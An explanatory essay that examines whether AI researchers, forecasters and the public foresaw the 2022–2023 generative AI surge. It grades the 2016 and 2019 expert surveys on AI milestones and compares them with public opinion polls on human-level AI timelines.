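# Did the public, AI researchers or forecasters anticipate the generative AI surge of 2022?

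## What happened in 2022 and 2023, and what would count as foreseeing it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. It improved quickly between spring 2022 and spring 2023. On 30 November 2022 the San Francisco AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, to the public, and a rush of investment and press coverage followed. Most of the systems involved were language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of writing and can then write, answer questions and produce code.

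Many people think nobody saw this coming. *Language models surprised us*, an essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised AI researchers, most other people, and even superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The essay's evidence concerns test scores and tasks such as essay writing. A forecaster could easily have predicted that progress without predicting how many people would use the technology, or the reverse.

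### The releases in order

In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. That was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Until then, developers usually had to retrain a model on thousands of examples for each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often manage with an instruction and a few worked examples typed in front of the question. It translated, answered trivia questions and did three-digit arithmetic, though it struggled with several tests of reading comprehension. It also wrote short news articles that readers could tell from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on such models. GPT-3 appeared two and a half years before ChatGPT,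 so people forecasting in 2021 or 2022 had evidence of fluent machine writing that those forecasting in 2016 lacked.

On 4 April 2022 Google introduced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes, write code and work through arithmetic problems. Two days later OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written captions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. One part of the system turns the caption into a string of numbers that summarises a fitting picture, and another generates the picture from that summary. The paper's samples include a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. The system could also edit pictures, for instance turning a photograph of a Victorian house into one of a modern house.

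Google followed at the end of June with Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reported that Minerva, which wrote out step-by-step solutions, got nearly a third of more than two hundred undergraduate science problems right. It also solved half of MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best published result had been 6.9%.

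Stability AI followed with Stable Diffusion on 22 August. Like DALL-E 2, it made pictures from captions, but the company had "released the whole thing", as the programmer Willison (2022) wrote a week later in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. People could download the model and run it at home if they had a good enough graphics card. The licence, set out in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, also allowed commercial use.

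OpenAI then released ChatGPT as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) said the model could hold a conversation, answer follow-up questions, help to fix code and admit mistakes, but warned that it sometimes gave plausible-sounding answers that were wrong. A million people signed up in the first five days (Willison, 2025), far more than OpenAI's own staff had expected.

GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023 and accepted images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, at around the top 10% of candidates. GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the original ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom 10%.

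### Four things a person could have predicted

The surge had at least four parts, and foreseeing each required a different kind of knowledge. "The surge" as a whole is therefore too vague for us to say whether anyone foresaw it.

The rise in **test scores** is the easiest part to grade, because a forecaster can name a score and a date, and the result can be checked later. AI researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, published in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. MATH, published in 2021, asks for worked answers and gives no options to choose from. On MMLU, GPT-3 got 44% right at a time when most models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5 reached 70.0% and GPT-4 86.4%. Planned Obsolescence puts the level of an expert in each subject at 89.8%.

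People disagree about what the scores mean. In the MATH paper, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, which makes a score of 50% look impressive. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay objected that those students had one hour for twenty problems and had to calculate by hand, and that many of the problems are routine. Someone who correctly forecast a score would therefore still have to guess how useful the model would be.

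**New everyday abilities**, such as writing a school essay, producing working code or answering an open-ended question well, are closer to what most people care about. Surveys call such tasks milestones and ask when AI will manage them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on simulated Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. It earned the top mark of 5 in US history, an exam that includes essays, but only a 2 in English literature, the same as GPT-3.5. Whether a forecast that AI would write "a good school essay" by 2023 came true may therefore depend on the subject and the marker.

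A third part was **a chat product with mass use**. This required little new technology, because the model underneath ChatGPT belonged to a series that had finished training in early 2022, as OpenAI noted at the launch. For the November release, OpenAI trained the model further for dialogue and offered it free on a simple web page. Someone could have predicted every GPT-3.5 test score exactly without foreseeing how many people would use ChatGPT. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for AI research (HAI), estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

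**Money and attention** came last. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. Private investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI that year, eight or nine times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, mentioned AI in 394 earnings calls, up from 266 in 2022.

A forecast in 2022 that AI investment would soar the next year would have come true only if it had been about generative AI in particular. A forecast about AI in general would have seemed right by the summer of 2023, but private investment in AI as a whole fell by 7.2% that year. The share of American job advertisements asking for AI skills also dropped, from 2.0% to 1.6%.

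### When a forecast counts

A forecast counts as foreseeing the surge if it was on record before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, predicted something specific enough for others to check, and said when it would happen.

"AI will change everything" meets neither of the other conditions. It is consistent with chatbots arriving in 2022, with chatbots arriving in 2060, and with driverless lorries arriving first. The events of 2023 do not confirm it, because nothing that happened by then could have proved it wrong. Such remarks are also so common that they do little to distinguish people who understood the technology from people who were merely enthusiastic.

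Lucky guesses are harder to deal with, because they can meet all three conditions. If a hundred people each make a bold, specific prediction with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, and the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Someone looking back in 2023 will find a correct prediction, while the failed ones will have been forgotten. Looking at everyone who answered the same question, or at everything one person predicted, including the failures, helps correct for this. The predictions should also come from written records, since people tend to remember their old expectations as closer to the outcome than they were.

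Timing affects how much credit a forecast deserves. A writer who predicted in October 2022 that computers would soon make pictures from captions would have met the deadline, but DALL-E 2 had already done this in April.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are hard to classify. They rely on a scaling law, a measured pattern in which a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. The company trained small models, the largest with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, fitted a curve to their errors and used it to predict GPT-4's final error accurately. Before training finished, it also registered predictions of how well GPT-4 would do on a set of short programming problems. These were close, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. As numerical forecasts, OpenAI's predictions are about as good as any in the field. But the company published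 them in March 2023 together with the results, so outsiders see only the predictions it chose to report. The forecasts are also narrow. OpenAI says that some abilities remain hard to predict, and an error curve doesn't show how well a model will write essays or whether it will attract customers.

### Four groups and their records

Most evidence of what AI researchers predicted comes from surveys. AI Impacts, a research group, asked them in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Planned Obsolescence points out that researchers rarely register predictions outside such surveys. Surveys are valuable because they preserve wrong answers as well as right ones, but respondents give each question little thought and lose nothing by being wrong.

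Practised forecasters give probabilities in tournaments and on prediction websites. Each question has a closing date and written rules for deciding the outcome, and an organiser scores the forecasts. The forecasters' record is therefore the clearest of the four, though it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

Technology commentators (journalists, investors, authors, bloggers) make their predictions in columns, books and talks. They choose their own subjects and seldom give a number or a date. There is no complete list of what they said, so lucky guesses are hardest to rule out for this group.

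Opinion polls are the evidence for what the general public expected. A good poll represents a whole country, which nothing else in the record does. However, pollsters tend to ask about broad topics, such as jobs and robots, over a decade or more, and a sensible answer to such a question may have no bearing on what a chatbot would do in 2022.

### How to score a forecast

Surveys usually report a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five researchers expect a milestone in 2024, 2026, 2030, 2045 and 2090, the median is 2030, while the average is 2043 because one distant guess raises it. The median alone doesn't show that two of the five expected the milestone well before 2030. A single forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster with a median of 2030 may still have given a 20% chance that it would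 happen by 2023.

A range is therefore more informative than a single figure. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that next year's best score on some test will be between 40% and 60%, and it turns out to be 68%. One such miss proves little, since it should happen one time in ten. If it happens on many questions, the ranges are too narrow. Even repeated misses should be interpreted cautiously in AI, because one new technique can raise several scores at once, so five misses may have a single cause and be no stronger evidence than one.

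The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scores are averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 10% to something that happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gives it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.81 is a bad result and 0.16 a fairly good one.

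Squaring the gap rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, but can make the first zero by saying exactly p. Exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average.

The person who said 60% is not necessarily the better forecaster. Suppose both people gave the same answers as before to ten questions of this kind, and only one of the ten events happened. The cautious forecaster would score 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09. The bold one would score 0.16 once and 0.36 nine times, a worse average of 0.34.

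## What AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2019

In May and June 2016, four years before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four co-authors asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do a long list of tasks. Some, such as writing a school essay or answering open-ended questions, resemble what people began using ChatGPT for in late 2022. In his June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander joked that no one had seen the change coming "except for the 352 experts who were asked to predict it".

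The researchers' predicted dates were about right on average, but several years too late for most language and coding tasks. Their well-known forecast about essays depends on how Grace and her colleagues worded the question.

### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (about 21%) replied. The questionnaire took about twelve minutes, and the invitation did not mention its subject, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to open it. Of the respondents, 82% worked in universities. A third said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when machines would match people at every task, so many of the answers were probably first thoughts.

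Each researcher saw four milestones chosen at random from a list of 32, so between 24 and 52 people answered about each one. Each forecast about essays or computer code therefore came from at most 52 of the 352 researchers.

The researchers predicted when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. This makes some forecasts hard to check. If AI has never beaten the best players of some video game, the task may be too hard, or no large laboratory may have tried.

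Grace and her colleagues also split the researchers at random into two halves and worded the question differently for each. The year group said how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The probability group gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two versions are logically equivalent, so a group that thinks a task has an even chance of being feasible within ten years should answer "ten years" to the first and "50%" to the second.

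### What the researchers expected

The table below shows median answers for about half the milestones in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The last column gives the year AI first managed each task, as judged by Alexander in June 2023.

| Kind | Task | Even chance by (year group) | Chance by 2026 (probability group) | First achieved, as of June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
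| Language and code | Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 25% | 2023 |
| | Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 50% | 2021 |
| | Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2021 | 50% | 2022 |
| | Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 50% | 2022 |
| | Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 40% | 2022 |
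| | Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | Not yet |
| | Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2022 | 40% | Not yet |
| Songs | Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | Not yet |
| Games | Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | 2019 |
| | Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | Not yet |
| | Beat the best players at StarCraft 2 | 2021 | 70% | Not yet |
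| Robotics | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Late 2021 | 55% | Not yet |
| | Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 57.5% | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university competition | 2051 | 5% | Not yet |
| | Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Not yet |

The year group expected robots to fold laundry before software could write a good essay. It expected machines to be able to assemble any Lego set and write a short sorting program in the same year. In 2016 the best-known successes of AI were in games, such as the board game Go, and in recognising images. The researchers may have expected progress to continue in the areas where they had seen it.

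Grace and colleagues combined the two groups by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. This gave AI an even chance of being able to write the essay by 2026, 9.6 years after the survey, which is the date in their paper's summary. Alexander's date of 2023 is based only on the year group's answers.

### Two gradings in 2023

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged which of the 32 milestones AI had reached by February 2023. He scored only the year group's forecasts, because the probability group's shortest horizon would not end for another three years. He counted ten milestones reached and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

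The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore shifted all their dates to test whether they had been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Either shift would have made the forecasts worse.

A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 from giving every milestone a 50% chance. Giving every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, because AI reached 31% of them, though nobody could have known that share in 2016. When Levermore randomly reassigned the researchers' forecasts to the wrong milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea which tasks would come first. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

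Alexander compared the date on which AI first managed each task with the year group's median. He reported that six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later, so he saw no consistent bias. His table has seven late milestones, or eight counting one that was only half a year late, but the balance is still fairly even. By his count, the researchers had been 90% sure of only one thing that didn't happen, a machine beating the best people at Angry Birds. Levermore thinks this was mainly because no laboratory seriously tried. Alexander stopped admiring the researchers after he looked at the 2022 repeat of the survey.

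Alexander and Levermore argued over several verdicts in the comments on Levermore's post. Levermore had at first counted StarCraft as a success, but changed his verdict after Alexander pointed out that AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. Alexander, after a few tests of ChatGPT, rated AI translation more highly than Levermore did. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they themselves translated web pages better than AI did. Alexander came to agree with Levermore, though he remained unsure.

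Whether AI had reached the Python code milestone depends on how one reads the task. The system was supposed to receive only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that language models had trained on published code, which includes standard sorting programs. Levermore replied that the restriction covered what the system receives when someone sets it the task, not its training. On Stein-Perlman's stricter reading, AI had not yet reached this milestone in 2023.

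The two published tables still differed on only one milestone, the essay. Levermore marked it as not reached, reasoning that if ChatGPT could write high-scoring essays unaided, somebody would have shown it publicly by February 2023. In the evidence he had found, a teacher gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. One of his readers then had ChatGPT answer the survey's sample question, on how whaling affected the industrial revolution, and sent the answer to a history teacher. She gave it 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for a British pupil aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade.

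Alexander thought essays were a central use of ChatGPT and dated the success to 2023. He later pointed to essays written by the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and Levermore agreed that these were good enough. Levermore did not change his table because Bing's chatbot came too late for his February deadline. The two graders therefore differed by only a few months.

Counting the essay as a success worsens the researchers' score from 0.21 to 0.24, even though Alexander treats the essay as their best forecast. This happens because of Levermore's method. Something AI had done by February 2023 must have been feasible up to a year earlier, so he scored the forecasts at the point 5.5 years after the survey. He also rounded probabilities down. The year group had given the essay a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven, so he treated it as a 10% forecast, for which a success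 scored 0.81. Levermore acknowledged that rounding down was unfair to the researchers.

About 70% of the researchers' total penalty comes from six milestones that Levermore scored at 10% and that AI nevertheless reached. These were writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining a game-playing machine's moves, transcribing speech, and turning a short video of a scene into one from another angle. Four of the six involve writing text or code. The researchers were too optimistic about StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry. Levermore also noted that AI had moved faster than forecast in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

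The average looks so good because the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. But the surge of 2022 was mostly in text, code and pictures, so a forecast that puts progress too late on text and too early on laundry is a poor forecast of the surge, even if it is accurate overall.

### The milestones in December 2026

Fifteen of the year group's 32 medians were exactly ten years, which put them in mid-2026. Because so many were the same round number, respondents seem more likely to have meant "not soon, but not too far off" than to have calculated a date.

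Several of those fifteen had come early. By Alexander's dating, AI wrote simple Python code in 2021, five years before the median forecast, and answered open-ended questions in 2022, four years before it. The essay is no longer in dispute either. Levermore thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met the standard, although he had not looked into it in depth. GPT-4's top mark in the Advanced Placement US history exam also suggests that it did. The year group's date of 2023 for essays was therefore very close.

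The laundry forecast was too optimistic. Its median date was the end of 2021, but Alexander still listed the task as out of reach in June 2023.

The predictions about songs are harder to judge, partly because a song can be "good enough" for the Top 40 without ever entering it. The researchers' median dates for a song worthy of the Top 40 and for a convincing imitation of Taylor Swift both fell in mid-2026, and both graders marked these tasks as not reached in 2023. If AI has managed either since then, the researchers' date was at most about three years too late.

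AI has progressed in mathematics much faster than the researchers expected. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the middle of the year AI had proved dozens of theorems, and the prediction seemed to have clearly failed, though the case looked more ambiguous on closer inspection. The 2016 milestone is stricter, because it requires AI to come up with theorems fit for such journals and to prove them routinely and without help. Even so, a median date of 2066 now looks decades too late.

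The probability group's first deadline, in 2026, has also passed. Its median probabilities for that date add up to an expected total of about 13 milestones out of 32. Alexander had already counted 11 by June 2023, three years before the deadline.

### How the wording changed the answers

The two groups gave very different forecasts for the essay. Respondents who were asked for a year thought AI had an even chance of writing it by 2023. Those who were asked for a probability gave it a 25% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2036. People who cite the survey as a correct prediction of ChatGPT's essays are relying on the first group's answers.

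The year group's median is also less firm than it looks, because only 20 people answered and their estimates ranged from one to 20 years. A quarter said four years or less, and another quarter said ten or more.

Both groups' forecasts for 2026 can now be scored on the first five language tasks in the table, all of which both graders eventually accepted that AI could do. The probability group scores 0.33 (lower is better), worse than someone who answered 50% for every task. The year group scores 0.20 or better. Choosing tasks in which AI succeeded favours the more optimistic group, so this comparison does not show which wording produces better forecasts in general. But researchers from the same population can seem fairly perceptive or rather slow in anticipating AI's progress in language, depending on how the question is asked.

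AI Impacts reported that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. Levermore disagreed that the effect was consistent, and the medians support him. The group asked for a year gave a median of exactly ten years for fifteen milestones. If the wording of the question made no difference, the group asked for a probability would have given each of these a median 50% chance of happening within ten years. Its median was below 50% for seven of them, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

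The wording of the question affected forecasts of human-level AI far more. Most respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which Grace and her colleagues defined as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event cannot come after the first. Yet respondents gave the first an even chance of happening within 45 years and the second an even chance within 122 years.

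The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do all tasks within twenty years, but only a 0.01% chance that it would be able to do all occupations. This thousandfold difference suggests that researchers did not have a settled view on the matter, and their views on when AI would write essays and Python code may not have been very settled either.

### What the survey left out

None of the 32 milestones concerned a general-purpose chatbot. The closest was telephone banking, which covers one narrow kind of conversation. No milestone involved making a picture from a written caption, which DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion could do in 2022.

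Grace and her colleagues also deliberately left the number of users out of the survey. In defining high-level machine intelligence, they told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and in defining a feasible task, they told them to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to build it. This was sensible for a study of technical progress, but it means that the 2016 answers contain no forecast about a free chatbot gaining a million users in five days or about the investment that followed.

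### The 2019 survey

Two of the five original authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, ran another survey with five new colleagues in the autumn of 2019, a few months before GPT-3. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2018, received 524 replies and used 296 of them for the forecasts (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

They changed the central question to require that a milestone be "achieved and made public" rather than just feasible. That standard is harder to meet but much easier to check. They also replaced the high-school essay with a ten-page college essay.

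Researchers surveyed in 2019 expected 13 of 18 comparable milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. They gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest this change may reflect recent advances in language models. Researchers seem to have been starting to notice the progress that led to the surge.

However, the result depends heavily on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues used a new method, which takes the medians of the fitted curves' parameters, and applied it to the 2016 answers as well. That alone moved the date predicted in 2016 for Python code from 2024 to 2031. They also published figures using the older method, under which only seven of the 18 milestones moved closer and eleven moved further away. Their statistical tests for a change across the milestones were inconclusive.

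For essays, the effect of the wording reversed in 2019. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point at 2029, while those who gave probabilities put it at 2024. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues offered the probability group horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years, whereas the 2016 survey offered 10, 20 and 50. The task and the standard also changed between the surveys, so the comparison is rough.

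The 2019 group gave an even chance that AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games by 2024. Only months later, in March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which Zhang and colleagues count as reaching this milestone, although Levermore and Alexander both marked the 2016 version as not reached.

The 2019 respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Their definition was looser than the one from 2016, because machines had to outperform the typical paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. With the new method of averaging, the 2016 forecast was 2058, so it had hardly changed after three years of progress.

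Zhang and colleagues also went back to the original 352 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Under the 2016 definition, the date by which this group gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant. It came mainly from the 22 who gave probabilities, whose median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Among the 27 who gave years, the median wait for an even chance fell from 47 years to 40. These 49 were the only researchers anyone had asked twice, and in 2019 they showed no clear sign of expecting human-level AI sooner than they had in 2016.

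## What opinion polls show the public expected, 2014 to early 2022

Before ChatGPT, ordinary people expected human-level AI much sooner than AI researchers did. Americans surveyed in 2018 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2026, while researchers had said 2061. Other answers from the same survey suggest that many respondents were answering "maybe", as people tend to do when they have never thought about a question, so the early date may not mean that the public sensed how fast AI was about to move.

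### What pollsters asked

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 questions on AI from 218 studies carried out between 2014 and 2023. Many polls recorded feelings about AI. In an early poll by Monmouth University, 42% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good. Pew Research Center (2017), an American polling organisation, found that 72% were worried about a future in which machines could do many human jobs and 33% were enthusiastic. Neither result is a forecast, since people can worry about something without expecting it soon.

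No pollster seems to have asked the public before ChatGPT's release when a computer would be able to hold a conversation or write something for them. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) lists 45 surveys, and its earliest question about AI text generation dates from 27 January 2023, two months after the launch. In that survey, the polling company YouGov asked only whether the technology was good or bad for society. The list covers only the US and summarises each survey briefly, so it may omit an earlier question.

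Pew Research Center came closest to asking about generative AI in February 2014, when it surveyed 1,001 American adults by telephone about what might happen in the next 50 years. One question was whether computers would become as good as humans at making important art, including novels, films, paintings and music. According to Pew's *Survey Questions* (2014), 16% said this would definitely happen, 35% said it probably would, 45% said it would not, and 1% volunteered that it already had.

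The public was fairly evenly split on something that might be 50 years away. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues two years later gave AI an even chance of writing a bestselling book by 2049, fifteen years before Pew's period ends. An important work of art is arguably a higher bar than a bestseller, and the share of people who say "probably" doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Still, on the one question that touched on machine writing, the public does not look more optimistic than the researchers.

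Better-educated people were more doubtful. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), 59% of college graduates said computers would not match human artists within 50 years. Overall, more Americans expected computers to match human artists than expected teleportation (39%), but far more expected custom-grown organs for transplant (81%).

Pew also asked which futuristic invention people would most like to own. Time travel got 9%, flying cars and bikes 6%, and personal robots 4%. None of Pew's published categories covered anything like a program that writes or answers questions, although 9% of answers were grouped under "other". Because people were naming things they wanted, their answers are weak evidence of what they expected.

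### Machines and jobs

Pollsters asked more often about work. In June and July 2015, Pew asked 2,001 American adults whether "robots and computers will do much of the work currently done by humans" within 50 years, and 65% said this would definitely or probably happen, according to MediaPost's *Majority Of Workers DON'T Fear For Their Jobs In Automated Workplace*. Yet 80% of those who answered about their own jobs expected those jobs to exist in their current form in 50 years. Graduates were again more sceptical, as 37% of them thought widespread automation unlikely, compared with 28% of people who had not attended college (Pew Research Center, 2016).

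In 2018 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked 2,021 people whether robots would "take over most human activities" within 30 years. AI Impacts lists the answers as 19% very likely, 33% somewhat likely, 23% not very likely and 25% unsure.

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. He asked them which of 70 occupations machines were likely to threaten within two decades. The readers chose 36.5 on average, the AI researchers 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. Tossing a coin for each occupation would give an average of 35. Walsh published only these averages, so his results do not show whether readers thought writers and programmers were more at risk than drivers.

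### Dates for human-level AI

Finally, Walsh asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, his definition of high-level machine intelligence. The readers' median dates were 2026, 2039 and 2060, and the AI researchers' were 2035, 2061 and 2109.

The readers, 85% of whom had a degree, were not representative of the public. They had all found the survey, which ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017, through an article about an AI program beating leading poker players. People who finish such an article and then volunteer for a survey probably find AI more impressive than most people do.

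Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to a much better sample. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults online for them from 6 to 14 June 2018 and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human (today)". Their example of a task, asking "subtle common-sense questions such as those that travel agents would ask", is about as close as any pollster came to describing a chatbot.

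Respondents estimated the chance that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, choosing from seven ranges, from under 5% to over 95%. The published medians were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Combining the answers with the method Grace and colleagues had used for the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2026.

The 54% figure comes from how Zhang and Dafoe treated people who said "don't know". They converted each band to its midpoint, so the nearest possible answers were 50% and 70%. They then gave the 13% who said "don't know" the average of everyone else's answers, 54%, and the median of the whole sample fell among them. Among people who gave an estimate, the median was in the 40% to 60% band. Of all respondents, 39% chose a band above 60%, 27% chose one below 40% and 20% chose the middle one. The correction is small, but it means that most Americans did not say that human-level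 AI would probably arrive within ten years.

The table compares these dates with those from the two surveys of researchers in 2016 and 2019.

| Survey | Who answered | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | AI researchers | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
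| Walsh, 2017 | Robotics experts | Same | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Readers of The Conversation | Same | 2039 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | American adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | AI researchers | 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the typical paid worker | 2060 |

### Whether the definition explains the gap

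The Americans were asked about an easier milestone than the researchers surveyed in 2016. Machines should be able to beat the median person at almost all tasks before they can beat every worker at every task, so the difference in wording might explain some of the 35-year gap.

Zhang and Dafoe suspected that the definition did not explain the gap, for two reasons. They thought the gap was too large, and they had found similar results in a July 2017 pilot study that used what they describe as the researchers' definition. Participants in the pilot, which ran on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, gave a median chance of 44% by 2027 and 62% by 2037.

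Neither reason is very convincing. When Grace and her colleagues asked researchers about all occupations instead of all tasks, the even-chance date moved by 77 years, so a change of wording can easily produce a gap of 35 years. The definition that Zhang and Dafoe quote from their pilot also differs from the one the researchers saw. It describes computers that "operate with the intelligence of an average human being" and doesn't require them to beat people at every task or to be cheaper.

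Other surveys support their conclusion better. Walsh gave his readers and his experts the same definition, and the two groups' dates were still 22 years apart. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues gave researchers a definition close to the one the American public had seen, and the researchers said 2060. So the difference in definitions probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The dates experts gave also depended on which experts were asked. Walsh discusses an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 170 people working on AI. The respondents' median date was 2040, almost the same as that of Walsh's readers. The largest group had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that, like people, can do many kinds of task, and tended to give earlier dates. People outside the field were therefore not the only ones to give early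 dates.

### Foresight or "maybe"?

As of December 2026, machines do not yet outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, many of which are physical. This does not refute the public's forecast, which gave machines an even chance of doing so by 2026. If machines reach that level before about mid-2043, halfway between the public's date of 2026 and the researchers' date of 2061, the public's date will have been closer.

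That could well happen, because many of the researchers' 2016 dates for language and mathematics turned out to be too late. Walsh advised that "public expectations may need to be dampened", and listed understanding natural language among the basic problems that AI still struggled with. Within six years, language was one of the areas where AI was improving fastest, and the public's expectation of faster progress has proved sounder than his advice.

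However, people can be closer to the truth without knowing anything about the subject. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents also estimated the chance of fifteen global disasters within ten years, and of thirteen problems caused by AI in the United States. GovAI's *Appendix C*, the survey's statistical appendix, gives average answers of 45% to 69% for the disasters and 55% to 69% for the AI problems. The average for high-level machine intelligence, 54%, would not stand out in either list. Respondents thought it about as likely as water crises and slightly less likely than a global recession.

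These answers can't all be good forecasts. If the disasters are independent, the averages imply that about eight of the fifteen would strike within ten years, each significantly harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe thought this was too many. They suggested, as one explanation, that people had centred their answers on the middle option, 40–60%, and they warned against taking the percentages literally. Their warning was about the disasters, but the question about machine intelligence used the same seven bands.

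If respondents tended to choose the middle option, that would also explain the date of 2026. The shortest period Zhang and Dafoe offered was ten years, so choosing the middle probability band for it implied an even chance by about 2028. If the shortest period had been twenty years, the same habit would have implied an even chance by about 2038. AI researchers' 2019 forecasts about essays may show the same effect.

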